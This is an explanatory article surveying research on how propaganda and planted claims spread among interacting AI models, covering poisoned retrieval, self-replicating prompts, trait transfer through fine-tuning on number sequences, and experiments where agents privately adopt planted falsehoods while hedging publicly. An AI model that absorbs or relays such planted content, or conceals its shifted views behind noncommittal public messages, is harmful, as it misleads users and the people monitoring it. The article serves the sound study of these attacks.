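# How propaganda spreads through networks of AI models and reaches people

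## Networks of AI models and the idea of propaganda

AI models increasingly take in text written by other AI models. For example, one model writes an article, a second finds it through a web search and repeats it in an answer, and a developer later uses both texts to train a third. Someone who inserts biased content at one point in such a chain may change what many models say, and so what people read. The size of the effect depends on how the models are connected and what each does with the text it receives.

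A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and produces a continuation or a reply. Developers make one by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program is good at predicting the text in a very large collection. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a United Nations body, notes that producing fluent text is easier than producing factual text, and that people often take confident wording as a sign of reliability. A model can therefore restate a planted claim as smoothly as a sound one, and readers can't easily tell the two apart by the wording.

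An agent is a language model with software that lets it act. It can search the web, run code or send messages, often over many steps that no person checks individually. The panel expects new risks when several agents interact, including miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Propaganda that passes from agent to agent would be another such risk.

### Four routes into a model's output

In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues write a language model as a function, *y* = *M*(*x*), where *x* is the prompt and *y* is the response. In this notation, outside text can alter an answer in two ways. It can change *M*, the model itself, during pretraining and fine-tuning, or it can change *x*, the text the model is given when it answers, through retrieval and conversation.

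Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the developer runs the model through billions or trillions of examples, many from the open web. A text in this collection can leave a trace in the weights that lasts as long as the model is in use, even if the original page is later deleted. Everyone who uses the model, or a product another company has built on it, is exposed. For a propagandist, however, this route is slow and uncertain. Developers filter what they collect, a single article is a minute share of the whole, and months may pass before anyone can talk to the finished model.

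Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller collection of texts that someone has chosen for a purpose, such as a hospital's radiology reports. Like the initial training, it changes the model's weights. The change lasts as long as anyone runs that version of the model, and it affects only that version's users. Each text can influence the model much more than in the initial training because there are fewer of them.

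In retrieval, a system searches the web or a database before it answers and adds what it finds to the prompt. The model's weights do not change, so a retrieved page influences only that answer. The page has influence again whenever a search returns it, until it is removed or falls in the search ranking. It affects only people whose questions retrieve it. They may be few, but they can include users of several rival companies' models at once, and the effect can begin within days of publication.

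The last route is the conversation, which includes the user's words, any documents the user pastes in, messages from other agents, and the model's own earlier replies, which the system feeds back as context. Without stored memory, this influence ends with the conversation and affects only the people and agents in it. But some systems save notes from one session and put them into the prompts of later ones, so a claim that enters the notes can influence answers until somebody deletes it. This usually affects one user, but if a team of agents shares a memory, it affects the whole team.

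These routes feed one another, since an answer based on a retrieved page can be published on the web and end up in the next model's training data. But they are not interchangeable, and experiments on networks of models often use one to stand for the rest. In *Tracking the perspectives of interacting language models*, Helm, Duderstadt and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned each model on another model's answers at every step, though they concede that nobody constantly updates deployed models this way. Such results bear most directly on what might happen over successive generations of models, while retrieval is more relevant to what a public chatbot will answer next week.

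### Models and texts as a graph

Helm and colleagues use a graph to show which parts of such a system can influence others. A graph is a set of points (vertices) and arrows between them (directed edges). Here the vertices are the models and the collections of text, and an arrow runs from one vertex to another if the first can influence the second. Arrows run from a database to any model that can search it or train on it, and from a model to any database whose contents its output can change.

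In a simple example, model A can edit a web page P, and models B and C can find the page through a search but cannot change it. The graph has three edges, A → P, P → B and P → C. If A writes on the page that a certain bridge is unsafe, B and C may both repeat it to their users. Nothing that B or C writes can reach A, because no arrow leads back. For many purposes, the graph can omit the page and show only A → B and A → C. An edge in this shorter graph is a one-way channel through which one model's output can influence another model. The edge shows only that influence is possible, since B may well find the page and disregard it.

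If B can also edit the page, it may look up the bridge, find A's warning and add a paragraph repeating it in its own words. When C searches, it then finds two passages that agree, and there may be no sign that the second came from the first. The extra arrow, B → P, makes a single source look like two. Helm and colleagues also allow the graph to change from step to step. An arrow can disappear, for instance, when a website's terms of use start to forbid retrieval or when a model loses its permission to write.

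Information usually changes as it moves along the arrows. Helm and colleagues define information diffusion as the process by which information "spreads and distorts" across individuals or groups, and the distortion deserves as much attention as the spread. Suppose A wrote that inspectors had found hairline cracks in two of the bridge's forty piers. B shortens this to "inspectors found cracks in the bridge", and C, when a user asks about a route, advises going another way. Each step is a defensible summary of the one before, but a researcher who searched C's answer for A's sentence would conclude that nothing had spread. The style of a message can spread as well as its content. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), a simulation with language-model agents, found that over time both opinions and wording moved toward those of the biased agents.

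Distortion can arise in a network of models without a propagandist, because the connections between models can by themselves make the network split or converge. In one of Helm and colleagues' simulations, five small models started from questions and answers about society and culture and five from science and mathematics. The distance between the groups grew about fifteenfold on average when models could learn only from their own group, but had almost vanished by the end when any model could learn from any other. Nobody in the simulation was pushing a position, so a change of opinion among models is not by itself evidence that somebody caused it on purpose.

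### What makes a message propaganda

Propaganda differs from drift in having a purpose. *Propaganda & Persuasion* (Jowett and O'Donnell, 2015) defines it as the "deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions, manipulate cognitions, and direct behavior" to get a response the propagandist wants. Jowett and O'Donnell consider that last condition the key to the definition. In their account, persuasion tries to satisfy the needs of both sides, whereas propaganda serves the sender, whatever the audience may think it is getting. They add that a selfish motive need not be a bad one. The word comes from the Latin for propagating or sowing, and they recount that it lost its neutral sense after 1622, when the Vatican founded a congregation to propagate the faith and oppose Protestantism.

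*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) uses a shorter version of the same idea, which suits networks of models best. It defines propaganda as a deliberate attempt to shape perceptions and behaviour to serve the sender's interest. The content may be true or false.

Some scholars would reject the word "deliberate". Jowett and O'Donnell report that the French theorist Jacques Ellul counted nearly all biased messages in a society as propaganda, even where the bias was unconscious. Ellul's formal definition, reproduced on the University of Illinois page *What is Propaganda?*, is narrower and refers to an organised group that wants something from a mass of individuals. On the broad view, any model with a slant from its training data would be a propagandist, and that would include almost every model. The narrower definition leaves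 something to investigate and avoids the question of whether a program can intend anything, because the intention can belong to the person or organisation that set the program to work.

Misinformation is false content, and the person who passes it on may not mean to deceive anyone. It overlaps with propaganda when somebody plants a falsehood for gain, but each also exists without the other. An influence operation is a campaign, which Goldstein and colleagues define as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience, whether or not the message is true. Such campaigns often put out propaganda, but propaganda can also come from an openly declared source. Some influence operations aim only to distract people rather than persuade them, by burying an unwelcome story under other content.

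Self-copying instructions are a separate danger, easily confused with propaganda in a network of models. Stenzel and colleagues describe texts that cause any model receiving them to reply with a similar text. They saw such texts arise without an attacker, when small models took their own output as the next input. When an attacker uses such a text, it works as a command. It exploits what Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call instruction boundary collapse, a model's failure to separate instructions from material it is only supposed to read.

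Propaganda offers a model reasons or evidence rather than orders, so defences against embedded orders do not stop it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should behave, requires Claude to treat instructions inside documents, search results or other agents' output as information, not as commands. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes a very similar rule from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A model that follows such a rule perfectly will ignore a web page's order to praise a product. But the rule does not protect it from a page that gives six plausible reasons why the product is good, because those reasons are already information. Anthropic also asks for "appropriate skepticism" toward unreliable websites, but this requires judgement about sources, which can go wrong in ways that following a simple prohibition cannot.

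### Three hard cases

An article in which every sentence is true is still propaganda if the writer left out every inconvenient fact to serve an interest. Jowett and O'Donnell class *The Battle of Midway*, John Ford's wartime film, as propaganda because it shaped viewers' perceptions to stir patriotism and vilify the enemy. They do so even though Ford filmed the actual battle, the source was known and nothing in the film was false. If a careless reporter had written the identical article, it would not be propaganda. A model that checks each sentence against the facts will pass both versions, so a researcher who wants to call one of them propaganda has to know something about where it came from.

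The second case is a model that repeats a planted falsehood in good faith. Nobody has told it to promote anything; it searched, found the claim and passed it on. Its answer is misinformation. The model is not a propagandist, although the planted claim is still doing the work its sender wanted, perhaps more effectively now that it comes from a source with no stake in the matter. It helps to keep the origin of a claim apart from its carriers. A network may contain a single origin and a great many carriers, and an investigator who looks for bad intentions in each model would find almost none. (Whether the carrier can be said to believe the claim is a further question, and a surprisingly hard one to test.)

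An advertiser who posts two hundred glowing reviews of a blender under invented names is also spreading propaganda, though some readers will resist using the same word for this as for a government's wartime broadcasts. The reviews are deliberate and systematic, and they serve the advertiser. Jowett and O'Donnell count advertising campaigns as systematic propaganda and discuss fake grassroots support for products under the same heading. Because the advertiser hides behind false names, the scheme also meets Goldstein and colleagues' definition of an influence operation, though they focus on politics. An advertisement under the maker's own name would be propaganda but not an influence operation, and one sincere review from a pleased customer would be neither. This definition of propaganda is broad and doesn't separate cases by how much harm they do. But a model that searches for blenders finds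 planted reviews in the same way as it would find planted political articles, and real campaigns against public chatbots have had both commercial and political motives.

### A few models or the whole network

A propaganda source is a member of a network that keeps promoting a single position and never updates on what the others say. Benign models are those that nobody has told to promote that position, and the source's reach is the share of them that hold or express it at a given time. Researchers have studied when one biased source changes a few models and when it changes the whole network. Helm and colleagues tested a version of this question with six small models, one of which stood in for a propaganda machine, and later work has given differing answers.

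Some research finds that bias injected into a few agents spreads little to the rest of the network. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) studied densely connected groups of agents running the small open model Qwen3-8B. When the experimenters injected bias into one, two or three agents, decisions shifted only to a limited degree. With four, the shift among the injected agents reached about 16 per cent, but the other agents moved much less. Another study found that spread depended on an agent's position in the network. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) followed fabricated claims through five rounds of communication. Claims from central agents spread faster and reached more of the network, while claims from agents at the edge often did not spread. These claims were errors, not propaganda, so the result is more relevant to how network connections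 carry claims than to how a persistent source spreads them.

The shape of the network also matters. *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (2026) tested networks of different shapes, each containing a wholly dishonest agent that tried to raise its own reputation. In a ring, where contacts are local, the agent could win a near-perfect reputation, but only in a small neighbourhood. In a small-world network, which adds a few long-range shortcuts to mostly local ties, its reputation often passed 0.95 out of 1. In dense networks, the agent reliably did well but rarely reached that level. Results varied most in small-world networks, where the same propaganda could be highly successful or backfire, which suggests a threshold between the two outcomes.

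## A simple propaganda machine among six models

Helm and colleagues designed the second of their three case studies to mimic "simple propaganda machines" and test how an attack on a few models affects the rest. It is an early result from very small models, with 410 million weights each. Most of the group's later experiments used models with seven or eight billion weights, which is still small. But the study varied both how many models the source could influence and how often, and the group has continued to use its method of measuring a model's position.

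### Five benign models and one source

The researchers trained Pythia-410m, a freely available language model, to answer questions and then made six copies of it. They fine-tuned each copy on 1,000 questions with one-sentence answers from Yahoo! Answers. Five copies got "Society & Culture" questions, and the sixth got "Science & Mathematics" questions. The sixth model is the propaganda source, though it wasn't trained to promote a particular message. It counted as an adversary only because its training gave it a different starting point from the other five.

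The models influence one another through interviews. At each step, a model asks one other model 100 questions, and the researchers then fine-tune the questioner on the answers. Influence therefore runs from the model that answers to the model that asks. The questions are drawn at random from a fixed bank of 200 science and mathematics questions.

In an ordinary step, the five benign models could question one another but not the source. In an attack step, each target could question only the source, while the other benign models could question one another or the targets. Attack steps came every two, five or ten steps, and the source had zero, one, two or five targets, which stayed the same throughout a run. A target got half of its training directly from the source when attacks came every two steps, and a tenth when they came every ten. The source never questioned the other models, so it learned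 nothing from them and kept its position.

### Perspective space and polarization

To tell whether a model has moved toward the source, researchers need a way to measure the distance between models that answer in free text. Helm and colleagues use the perspective space, a map that places models with similar answers close together. They build it as follows.

1. They put the same questions to every model. Here these are the 200 questions in the bank.
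2. They run each answer through an embedding model, a separate program that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. For every pair of models they compare the lists question by question, square the differences, add them all up and take the square root. This gives one distance per pair.
4. They apply multidimensional scaling, a procedure that takes a table of distances and places points so that the gaps between them match the table as closely as possible.

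The last step places every model at every moment of the run on the same map. For their results, Helm and colleagues use only the map's first dimension, so a single number describes each model at each moment.

Suppose there are two questions and an embedding that turns each answer into one number. Model A's answers become (1, 1), model B's become (4, 5) and the source's become (7, 9). The distance from A to B is √(3² + 4²) = 5, the distance from B to the source is also 5, and the distance from A to the source is 10. A line with A at 0, B at 5 and the source at 10 reproduces all three distances exactly. With more models and longer lists of numbers, a one-dimensional map can rarely reproduce every distance exactly.

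Polarization, in this experiment, is the gap between the benign models' average position and the source, divided by the same gap at the start:

*P*(*t*) = (gap at step *t*) / (gap at step 0)

Polarization begins at 1 and falls to 0 if the benign average matches the source. In the example, the benign average is 2.5 and the initial gap is 7.5. If A later moves to 3 and B to 8, the average becomes 5.5, the gap shrinks to 4.5, and polarization is 4.5 / 7.5 = 0.6. It would also be 0.6 if B had stayed at 5 and A had moved to 6. So polarization does not measure the source's reach, because a small shift in every model and a large shift in one can produce the same number.

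The map also depends on which questions are used. Helm and colleagues showed this with fifteen models, five trained on each of three topics. Questions relevant to the differences between the topics separated the models into clear clusters, while unrelated questions separated them much less clearly.

### One, two and five targets

When the source had no targets, the benign models still wandered for a while and then settled into what Helm and colleagues call a model sink, a region of the perspective space where models tend to stay. Sinks also formed in their larger first case study, where 25 similar models questioned one another freely and ended up moving back and forth among three sinks. In a second version, each model could learn only from its nearest neighbour from step 21 on, and the models then stayed in whichever sink was close by. The researchers see this behaviour as a wider form of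 model collapse, in which a single model repeatedly trained on its own output loses the variety of the original data.

The table shows the results for attacks at every other step. The values in the middle column follow from the design, since a non-target always chooses at random among the four other benign models.

| Targets | Chance that a non-target questions a target at a given step | Polarization |
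|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | rises |
| 1 | 1 in 4 | roughly stable |
| 2 | 1 in 2 | drifts slowly toward zero |
| 5 | no non-targets remain | falls quickly toward zero |

When left alone, the benign models moved away from the source. A source with a single target was enough to stop this, so the flat line for one target doesn't mean the attack failed. The target moved toward the source after an attack and back toward the other four models after an ordinary step, and the sink disappeared.

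With two targets, the swings became smaller over time because the non-targets were drifting toward the source, so the targets had less distance to swing back. By step 20, the non-targets' average position was nearer to the source than to its starting point. Helm and colleagues conclude that the source had compromised the entire system by targeting only a minority of the models. This fairly describes the run they plot in detail, but polarization across their five sets of benign models fell only slowly.

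The non-targets never questioned the source, so its influence could reach them only through other models. Suppose the targets are A and B and the others are C, D and E. At step 2, A trains on a hundred of the source's answers. At step 3, C questions A and trains on answers that now partly reflect the source's. At step 4, D questions C and picks up some of the source's influence, though it has had no contact with the source or either target. The effect weakens each time it is passed on, because A's answers mix its old habits with its new ones, and Helm and colleagues found that non-targets moved less than targets. Adding a second target doubles the number of entry points and also hinders recovery. A lone target always recovers by questioning models the source has never trained directly, but when there are two targets, each spends a quarter of its ordinary steps questioning the other.

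With five targets, however, every benign model learns directly from the source. The rapid takeover therefore shows how strong the source's lessons are when nothing dilutes them, but it shows little about how content spreads through a network.

Longer gaps between attacks let the benign average recover. With an attack every tenth step, a target has nine ordinary steps in which to train on its peers' answers. Helm and colleagues think the random choice of questions also helps, because each attack covers only half of the 200 questions and the target can still pass on to its peers the answers that the attack does not directly retrain. This is plausible, but they did not test it by running a version with all 200 questions. Even at the lower attack frequencies, having more targets made the system more vulnerable.

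Cutting contact may not be the best defence, though the results might suggest it, because in the third case study isolation alone produced the fifteenfold separation between the society and science groups.

### A topic in place of a false claim

It is doubtful that the source in this experiment spread anything that should be called propaganda. It was trained on science questions, and both the interviews and the measurements used science questions. A benign model that moved toward it may simply have been learning to answer such questions the way the source does. Helm and colleagues report no accuracy scores, so their result doesn't rule out that the benign models improved. The benign models also had no opposing answers to the questions for the source to overcome. A falsehood that contradicts what a model has already learned might spread much less easily.

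Some of the movement might also reflect style rather than views, because an embedding captures wording as well as content. A model that copied the source's phrasing but none of its views would still move toward it on Helm and colleagues' map. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, neutral agents adopted the biased agents' vocabulary even in set-ups where their numerical opinions had moved only moderately.

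Helm and colleagues trained six copies of one model on each other's output, and fine-tuning can pass preferences between copies of a model even when no reader would find them in the text. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a model instructed to love owls wrote only sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out every reference to the trait, then fine-tuned a copy of the same model on the numbers. The copy named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Some of the change Helm and colleagues measured may have happened this way, but a source could not use this effect to influence a different model that finds its text through a web search.

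The experiment may understate the danger because the source never adapted, whereas a human propagandist would notice which arguments worked and repeat them. It may also overstate the danger, because a target in an attack step received messages only from the source, while a chatbot that searches the web usually reads several pages at once. The models were also fine-tuned after every exchange, which made the effects last, and developers do not do this with deployed models. Finally, the same model played the source in every run, so its peculiarities may have affected the results.

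These doubts apply most to the size and speed of the takeover. They matter less for the comparisons between runs, because the runs with one, two and five targets all used the same source, questions and training. It is reasonable to conclude that a model that learns from a source becomes a channel to models the source cannot reach, and that the number of such channels and the time between attacks both matter. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, a later paper, supports a related point with a newer model and an explicit bias. It found that a small percentage of biased agents significantly shifted the rest, and did so faster among agents running Llama 3.2 than in a classical model of opinion averaging.

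### Memory in place of retraining

Within weeks, members of the same group had replaced retraining with updates to a database, which left the models' weights unchanged. In *Investigating social alignment via mirroring in a system of interacting language models*, McGuinness, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave each of thirty agents running Llama-2-7B-Chat a private database of sentences about the beauty of various flowers. At every step, each agent described the prettiest flower in one sentence, then consulted one other agent and added the reply to its own database. An agent's silo was the set of agents that named the same flower.

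The researchers varied the range of communication, which is how many of the agents with the most similar answers each agent could consult. They also varied mirroring, the probability that the consulted agent would simply repeat the questioner's opinion. After 80 steps, agents with a short range had typically split into several stable silos. When agents could consult about half of the others, they usually agreed on one flower. When they could consult nearly everyone, several silos often remained, with agents jumping between them or one silo slowly absorbing the rest. More mirroring delayed agreement, because an agent that hears its own view repeated learns nothing new.

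This experiment had no propaganda source, but it answers part of the complaint about retraining by showing that models can influence one another enough to form camps through stored text alone. It also suggests that a propaganda source would have trouble reaching agents outside its neighbourhood if agents consult only those who already agree with them, although the experiment didn't test this.

Running thirty language models is slow, and their inner workings are hard to analyse. *Gaussian mixture models as a proxy for interacting language models* (Wang, Sharifi Kiasari and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces each language model with an agent simple enough to prove theorems about. Each agent is a Gaussian mixture model, which is a weighted set of bell curves, or Gaussians. Each curve represents a topic or opinion, and its weight shows how strongly the agent favours it. To answer a question,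 the agent draws a random point from its mixture. It also has a memory, a short list of points it has received. A new point replaces the stored point farthest from it, and the agent then adjusts its weights to fit the list.

For the proofs there are only two opinions, one centred on −1 and the other on +1, both with standard deviation σ. An agent gives weight *w* to the first and 1 − *w* to the second. When its memory holds *r* points, its new weight is the average, over those points, of

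*h*(*w*, *x*) = *w* / (*w* + (1 − *w*)e^(2*x*/σ²))

This is the probability, given the agent's current weights, that the point *x* came from the first opinion. Suppose an undecided agent has *w* = 0.5 and σ = 1, and its memory holds two points at −1 and three at +1. Each point at −1 gives *h* = 0.88 and each point at +1 gives *h* = 0.12, so the new weight is (2 × 0.88 + 3 × 0.12) / 5, or about 0.42. If the next message leaves the memory with the same balance, the weight falls again, to 0.39. The agent becomes more certain even though the balance of evidence hasn't changed, because it interprets the same points using a weight they have already shifted.

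The theorems concern what the proxy study also calls polarization, though the term means something different here from Helm and colleagues' measure. A system is polarized when every agent is almost wholly committed to one opinion or the other, even if they all choose the same one. Wang and colleagues prove that any starting state has a fixed chance, perhaps a tiny one, of leading to polarization within (5*r* + 2)*m* updates, where *r* is the number of memories each agent has and *m* is the number of agents. For thirty agents with five memories each, that is 810 updates, or 27 per agent. Because the same chance recurs in every such stretch, the system is certain to polarize eventually.

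How long a split lasts depends on how much the opinions overlap. If thirty agents have split into two camps and each consults only its nearest neighbours, the probability that the split survives about 200 further updates is at least 99.9 per cent for σ = 0.1. For σ = 0.2 the guarantee drops to about 8 per cent. (These are lower bounds, and the true probabilities may be higher.)

All fifty simulations with the proxy, each 200 steps long with agents free to consult anyone, ended with a single silo. In the flower experiment, two silos had seemed able to trade members indefinitely, but the language models also converged when the researchers ran them for longer. As one silo grows, agents are more likely to consult one of its members, so it grows faster. A network that looks stably divided may just not have run for long enough to converge.

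The proxy is a limited guide to propaganda. All of its agents can change their opinions, so the theorems describe how a group settles on an opinion, not how an outsider imposes one. Simpler averaging models do give exact results for a source that never changes its opinion. The memory rule also favours agreement, because an agent first discards the stored point that conflicts most with a new message. A system that deliberately kept conflicting evidence could behave quite differently.

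### Different models and a shared pool of posts

The language models in these experiments shared a common origin, so it is unclear whether models with different origins would also converge. *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used models from three companies: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek's 7B chat model and Mistral-7B. The shared "internet" began as twenty posts about cryptocurrencies, seven positive, seven neutral and six negative. At each step, every model read a random half of the posts and added one sentence on Bitcoin's prospects. After sixty steps, the models had written nine-tenths of the posts.

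The overall distance between the models' answers fell from above 20 to about 5. At the start, Llama predicted a stable price of around $30,000, while the DeepSeek model wrote about large companies adopting the currency. By the end, all three models produced nearly the same sentence about mainstream adoption, institutional integration, regulation, volatility and security concerns. So models can converge without a common base model, retraining or a propagandist.

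### Telling a real shift from noise

Helm and colleagues had judged movement on their maps mainly by eye and by summary measures such as polarization. Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, added a statistical test for whether a model's answers at two dates differ by more than chance would explain. The test pools the answers from both dates, randomly splits them into two groups many times, and checks how often the distance between the groups is at least as large as the distance between the original two sets of answers.

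They tried the test on 99 simulated members of the US Congress, each a copy of Ministral-8B that answered using the real politician's tweets up to a given date between 2018 and 2024. On questions about public health, the largest shifts clustered around the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic. Questions about general politics showed a weaker pattern that was not statistically significant, and questions about candy and chocolate showed no pattern. In simulations, the test raised false alarms for 5 to 10 per cent of unchanged agents, against a target of 5 per cent.

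Such a test can show that a model's answers have changed, but not why. A propaganda source, a new search index and a real event in the world might produce the same change, and telling them apart takes a controlled experiment or outside knowledge. Agents that learn from their surroundings are even harder to monitor, because they are supposed to change. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) found a trade-off between tolerating legitimate learning and catching hostile influence.

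The choice of questions remains the weakest part of the method. Bridgeford and Helm say the method's dependence on this choice is fundamental but poorly understood, and they have no principled rule for when a set of questions is broad enough. An analyst who had asked the simulated politicians only about chocolate would have missed the effect of the pandemic. A propaganda source can choose any topic, and an analyst who doesn't know which one has to guess what questions would expose the propaganda.

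## What counts as a belief in an AI model

A perspective space shows that a model's answers have moved, but a model can answer the same question differently depending on who will read the reply and what text comes before it. The claim that a campaign changed a model's belief could therefore mean at least four things:

1. Its public statements changed, meaning what it writes where other models can read it.
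2. Its private answers changed. A researcher asks the model separately and no other model sees the reply, but the prompt usually still contains the earlier conversation.
3. Its answers changed even after somebody removed the conversation from the prompt.
4. Its behaviour changed in a later task, such as which tool it picks or which pages it opens.

Suppose several agents are discussing the bridge with hairline cracks, and one keeps insisting that it is about to collapse. Another agent tells the group that somebody should look up the inspection report. A researcher asks this second agent privately whether the bridge is safe, and it answers no. The researcher deletes the discussion and asks again, and it answers yes. Back in the original session, a haulage firm asks the agent for a route, and it sends the lorry over the bridge. Of these four responses, the campaign has changed only the first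 private answer.

### Ten agents and a false answer

In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared agents' public statements with their private answers throughout a discussion. Ten agents, all running the same model, discussed one factual question for 16 rounds. Zero, one or three of them were propaganda sources, told to argue confidently and politely for the same false answer without inventing citations. The benign agents had only a name, a trait such as "historian" and a request to chat naturally. Nobody warned them about the sources or asked them to check facts. Each agent spoke once per round, in random order, and could see the previous five rounds.

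After every round, the researchers asked each benign agent the factual question in a separate call. They included the last five rounds in the prompt and asked the agent to answer based on its knowledge and the discussion. Another language model labelled these private answers as true, false, mixed or uncertain. It also labelled each public message as endorsing, rejecting, hedging on or ignoring the false claim.

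The 143 questions came from three public collections, CounterFact, PopQA and SimpleQA. The researchers kept only questions that a screening model often answered correctly and almost never answered with the planted falsehood, so any later false answer probably came from the discussion. They ran the experiment on six models, none of them among the strongest of 2026: Hy3-preview, Qwen3.5-Flash, Mistral-Small-3.2, Gemma 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-120B.

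Without a source, an average of 0.6 per cent of benign agents gave the false answer privately at the end. The average was 44.8 per cent with one source and 60.5 per cent with three. With one source, the figure ranged from 19 to 74 per cent across the 18 combinations of model and question set. About 80 per cent of the change had happened by the fourth round.

Agents often gave the false answer privately without endorsing it in the chat. Huang and colleagues looked at the messages benign agents sent after a source had spoken. With three sources, the agents privately gave the false answer after 51.6 per cent of these messages, but only 19.7 per cent of the messages endorsed it. When an agent's private answer was false, its public message ignored the claim or hedged on it 58 per cent of the time, and sometimes rejected it.

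One group discussed the birthplace of the painter Jan van de Cappelle, who was born in Amsterdam, but three sources insisted it was Orchies, a town in France. Before the second round, an agent named Grace privately answered Orchies. In the chat, it then noted how many participants had come across Amsterdam and asked what might explain the discrepancy. After the round, it privately answered Orchies again and added that the many sources giving Amsterdam were wrong.

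Timing probably doesn't explain most of the gap. An agent might speak first and change its answer later in the round, but in 87.7 per cent of the turns with a false answer after the round, the agent had already given that answer before it. Labelling errors are a more serious worry. A second labelling model agreed with the first on 87.5 per cent of a sample of private answers, but public stance in a free-flowing chat is harder to judge. Huang and colleagues concede that they may have undercounted implicit endorsements, which would make the true gap smaller.

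*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) found the opposite gap. Depending on the model, 64 to 94 per cent of agents that privately opposed a policy went along with it in public. Differences in method reduce the conflict between the two results. YS assigned the private views by prompt, told the dissenters that they wanted to fit in, and asked for private views only before the discussion, so the experiment could not detect a private change. Without the instruction to fit in and the hint that everyone else agreed, conformity was still 52 to 92 per cent. YS also counted a neutral remark as conforming, while Huang and colleagues did not count a hedge as an endorsement. A noncommittal message like Grace's can therefore count towards public agreement in YS's study and towards hidden adoption in Huang and colleagues' study.

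### Why honest peers gave little protection

To test whether benign agents in a group correct one another, Huang and colleagues also paired a single benign agent with a single source. The source wrote half of all messages in the pair, compared with a tenth in the group of ten. Yet 45.6 per cent of the lone agents ended with the false answer, against 39.3 per cent of the benign agents in groups facing the same questions, and the difference was not statistically significant. It also averages over opposite effects in different models. GPT-OSS-120B ended with the false answer much more often alone (83.3 per cent, against 45.9 in groups), while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so much more often in groups (70.7 per cent, against 46.7 alone).

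Part of the explanation is that agents that knew the truth often failed to defend it. With three sources present, agents whose private answer was still true rejected the false claim in only 61.9 per cent of their turns. They almost never endorsed it, but in most of the remaining turns they hedged or moved on. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment in which agents wrote a private and a public answer in the same reply. Groups benefited less from discussion when agents kept their disagreement to themselves.

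Agents that had adopted the false answer seem to have helped spread it. An agent's chance of switching in a given round was 9 per cent when no benign peer had switched and 66 per cent when five or more had. Some of this difference may be due to the question rather than the peers, since many agents will switch anyway on a question they are all unsure about.

Knowing the correct answer beforehand did little to keep a model from ending with the false one. Hy3-preview and GPT-OSS-120B each answered 85 per cent of the CounterFact questions correctly before any discussion. When faced with three sources, Hy3-preview ended with the false answer on 25 per cent of the facts it had known, and GPT-OSS-120B on 80 per cent. Six models are too few to establish a general relationship, but this comparison shows that a test of a model's knowledge can't be used to measure its resistance.

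### Reporting the chat or giving one's own view

These private answers may not be beliefs. The prompt contained the chat and told the agent to use it, so an agent that answered "Orchies" may only have been reporting what the group had said. Huang and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the saved prompts for a sample of the questions and changing the instruction. They asked for the answer the agent itself believed, then asked again with the agent's earlier messages under an anonymous label, in case it was only trying to be consistent with itself. Finally, they asked what the group had concluded.

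| What the researchers asked for | False answers at the end, with three sources |
|---|---|
| An answer based on knowledge and the discussion | 58.8% |
| The agent's own view | 53.1% |
| The agent's own view, with its earlier messages anonymised | 53.9% |
| The group's conclusion | 61.5% |

When asked for their own view, agents kept 86.4 per cent of their false answers and returned to the true answer in 9.1 per cent of cases. They could also tell their own view from the group's, since 13.7 per cent of the agents that reported that the group had settled on the false answer gave the true one as their own. So most of the false answers were not just summaries of the chat, although this varied by model. Gemma's rate of false answers fell from 69.8 to 54.8 per cent when the question changed, while Mistral's did not fall.

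The test doesn't show that the agents were reasoning badly. If an agent's recall of a painter's birthplace is unreliable, confident claims from three other agents are some evidence, and deferring to them may be sensible. The test also can't show a lasting change, because the recent chat was still in the prompt for every version of the question.

### After the conversation is gone

A conversation does not change a model's weights, so deleting the conversation must return the model to its original answers, apart from random variation between replies. Huang and colleagues' agents initially gave false answers at a rate of 0.2 per cent.

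People are more likely to tell a model to ignore something than to delete it. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested how well this works on seven small open models. A simulated user pushed a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question more and more insistently, then took it back. On the harder of two question sets, Mistral-7B gave the wrong answer a probability of 9 per cent in a fresh conversation and 92 per cent under pressure. After the user asked it to ignore the earlier claims, the probability was still 75 per cent.

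Deleting the conversation history restored the original behaviour in all 14 combinations of model and question set, as expected. Replacing the history with a neutral summary worked in 11, and instructing the model to ignore it worked in only two. With the history still in place, adding trusted evidence for the right answer raised accuracy from 37 to 93 per cent, though Shnaidman built that evidence from the benchmark's own answers. The histories included both the user's pressure and the models' earlier wrong replies, so the experiment does not show whether the models were deferring to the user or staying consistent with those replies.

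*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) counts a change in GPT-4o-mini's belief as genuine if the model repeats its new answer when asked again without the persuasive context. This test is stricter than asking during the argument. But if the prompt is completely fresh, a false answer would have to come from chance or from uncertainty the model had before the argument.

### Answers and later actions

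Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, compared what models said with what they did. A model that says it supports veganism, for example, might not choose a vegan restaurant when it makes a booking. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 per cent of cases and its actions in 40.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position less often than its actions (24.9 per cent against 40.0 per cent), so neither measure can safely replace the other. Geng and colleagues measured both immediately after the debate, so their results don't show how long either change would last.

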